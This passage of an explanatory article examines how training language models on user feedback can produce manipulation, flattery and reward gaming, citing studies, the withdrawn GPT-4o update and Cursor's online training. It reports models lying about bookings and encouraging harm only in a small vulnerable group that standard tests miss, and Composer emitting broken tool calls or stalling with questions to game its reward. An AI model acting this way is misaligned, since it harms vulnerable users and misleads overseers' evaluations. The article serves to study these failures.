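Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, while the others gave bad ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful acts in that group while treating the rest properly. It distinguished the two groups by descriptions of the users' character in the conversation. A model that couldn't distinguish them would have had to treat everyone alike, and encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users to please 2%. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate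 it.

Two remedies worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot then switched from lying about successful bookings to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. To detect the behaviour, a company would have to examine conversations with the vulnerable group, which it might not know existed.

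The study shows that the training method can produce targeted manipulation. The effect isn't limited to one model, since the researchers found similar harms with Google's Gemma 2 models. How often it happens depends on how many real users reward harmful replies, which can't be measured with simulated users.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

A related problem appeared in a deployed chatbot the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

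OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, including rewards for correct, safe and well-liked answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though users' tastes are the same.

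This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and we can't attribute the flattery to the clicks alone because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. This kind of user comparison works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because it selects whole models by how users respond to them, and here it favoured the flattering one.

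The episode is good evidence that a real system can learn to exploit a preference that users already have. It is weak evidence about influence on beliefs, because OpenAI reports no measurement of how the flattery affected users. Nothing in the account suggests that the model gained by making users like flattery more.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help if users come to regret flattery, but optimizing over a longer horizon can bring back the incentive from Bob's case.

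### Retraining on live users every few hours

OpenAI's updates came weeks or months apart, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains a model on its users' responses several times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes this model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the probability of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), so a model that maximises the reward suggests an edit only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it.

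Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users didn't want, which looks like better prediction rather than influence on users.

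Jain's math assumes that the programmers' code comes from a fixed distribution. The model is rewarded when a user accepts a suggestion, but not for how the accepted code changes the files in which it will make later suggestions. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this hides any incentive to shape future code. The update still includes a suggestion's direct effect on the user's response, so a mediocre edit presented persuasively enough to be accepted earns as much reward as a good one.

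In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are Cursor's own figures, reported without margins of error, but they come from users' actual work.

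The researchers also report two ways in which Composer gamed the reward:

- Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which saved it from a bad score. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

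The broken calls are a clear case of auto-induced distributional shift, because the model's own output determined which of its attempts entered the training data. This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose that on hard tasks the model makes a real attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most real attempts fail, and each failure makes the next real attempt less likely. Broken calls aren't penalized, so their share grows.

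Neither trick worked by changing what programmers wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than simulated ones, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. That is plausible for programmers who notice when the code doesn't work. It is less reassuring when a model learns to please people while harming them, or misbehaves only with a small group, because neither problem would necessarily lead to complaints or lower the average.

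### When users thank a model for failing

Months of training on users' reactions may also damage a model that never manipulates anyone. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment* with two versions of Qwen3, a language model small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model tried 30 tasks, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated shop, and that night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", the longest lasting a year, and varied who did the judging.

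On a fixed set of shopping tasks, the untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. The table gives the average after 14 days.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's true outcome | 63 |
| The simulated user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. In the year-long runs, those that also read the user's reaction fell from a peak of 52 to an average of 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

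Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to classify users' reactions and kept it fixed so that the learner couldn't change its judge. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and some politely thanked the assistant before giving up. The judge classified some of these thanks as success. Three of five lives fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day, after learning from one to three failures each. They stopped buying anything, which produced more failures and more polite exits to learn from.

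A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five lives at 53 to 60 for two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Almost all of their lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

A judge that sees only users' reactions can't detect failures the users don't know about. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the assistant had done the job. They sincerely thanked it, and the strict judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate across all the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because most of the training examples came from airline bookings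 and the model lost other skills.

Across 97 shopping lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. Part of this correlation is circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence because every life started from about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven had a final score of 3 or below.

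In the shopping test, most of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. Kongsilp's models are also tiny by current standards, and the users are simulated. But simulation makes it possible to separate the model's effect on its own training data from changes in the users, which field data mix together. The users' way of reacting stayed the same throughout each life, so the decline came from the model's effect on its data.

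### Would users' requests have changed anyway?

A chatbot's users change for many reasons, such as new features, new jobs or growing familiarity with chatbots. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how users' requests changed in WildChat, a collection of about a million requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English requests into 12 periods of roughly a month.

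The score used to measure the drift is 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Requests from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and the gap widened with time. Requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05.

The researchers then trained small language models on requests up to a certain month, together with the answers that OpenAI's models had given, and tested them on requests from a later month. GPT-4o judged whether their answers were better than those of a model whose training data ran up to that later month. The models with older data lost 44% of these comparisons, won 37% and tied most of the rest, so stale data made a modest difference. The paper's headline figure, that models lost 73% of comparisons on average, also covers models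 tested on unfamiliar groups of users and places, which lost nearly 90% of the time.

None of these small models ever served the people in WildChat, so they can't have caused the drift. The drift gives a rough idea of how much a chatbot's inputs might change in a year even if the chatbot had no influence on its users, though the OpenAI models those people were using may have caused some of it. In the researchers' samples, later requests were longer and had more detailed instructions, which fits people learning how to get good answers from a chatbot. New users with different habits could also explain the change.

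To separate the two causes, a company could keep a random tenth of its users on the old model, as the bank could with its old flat rate. Suppose that after six months, the average request has grown from 50 words to 70 with the new model and to 65 with the old one. The new model caused 5 of the 20 added words, and the other 15 would have come without it. This comparison misses effects that spread between the groups, as when people copy requests that others share online.

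The comparisons that OpenAI and Cursor ran before releasing new models share this advantage. Both groups of users were compared over the same period, so outside changes affected them equally and cancel out. A developer that instead compares each version with the previous one every few hours can easily mistake an effect of the time of day for an effect of the model. The mix of users' locations changes during the day, since programmers in Tokyo work while those in California sleep, and requests in WildChat varied much more by location than over a few months.
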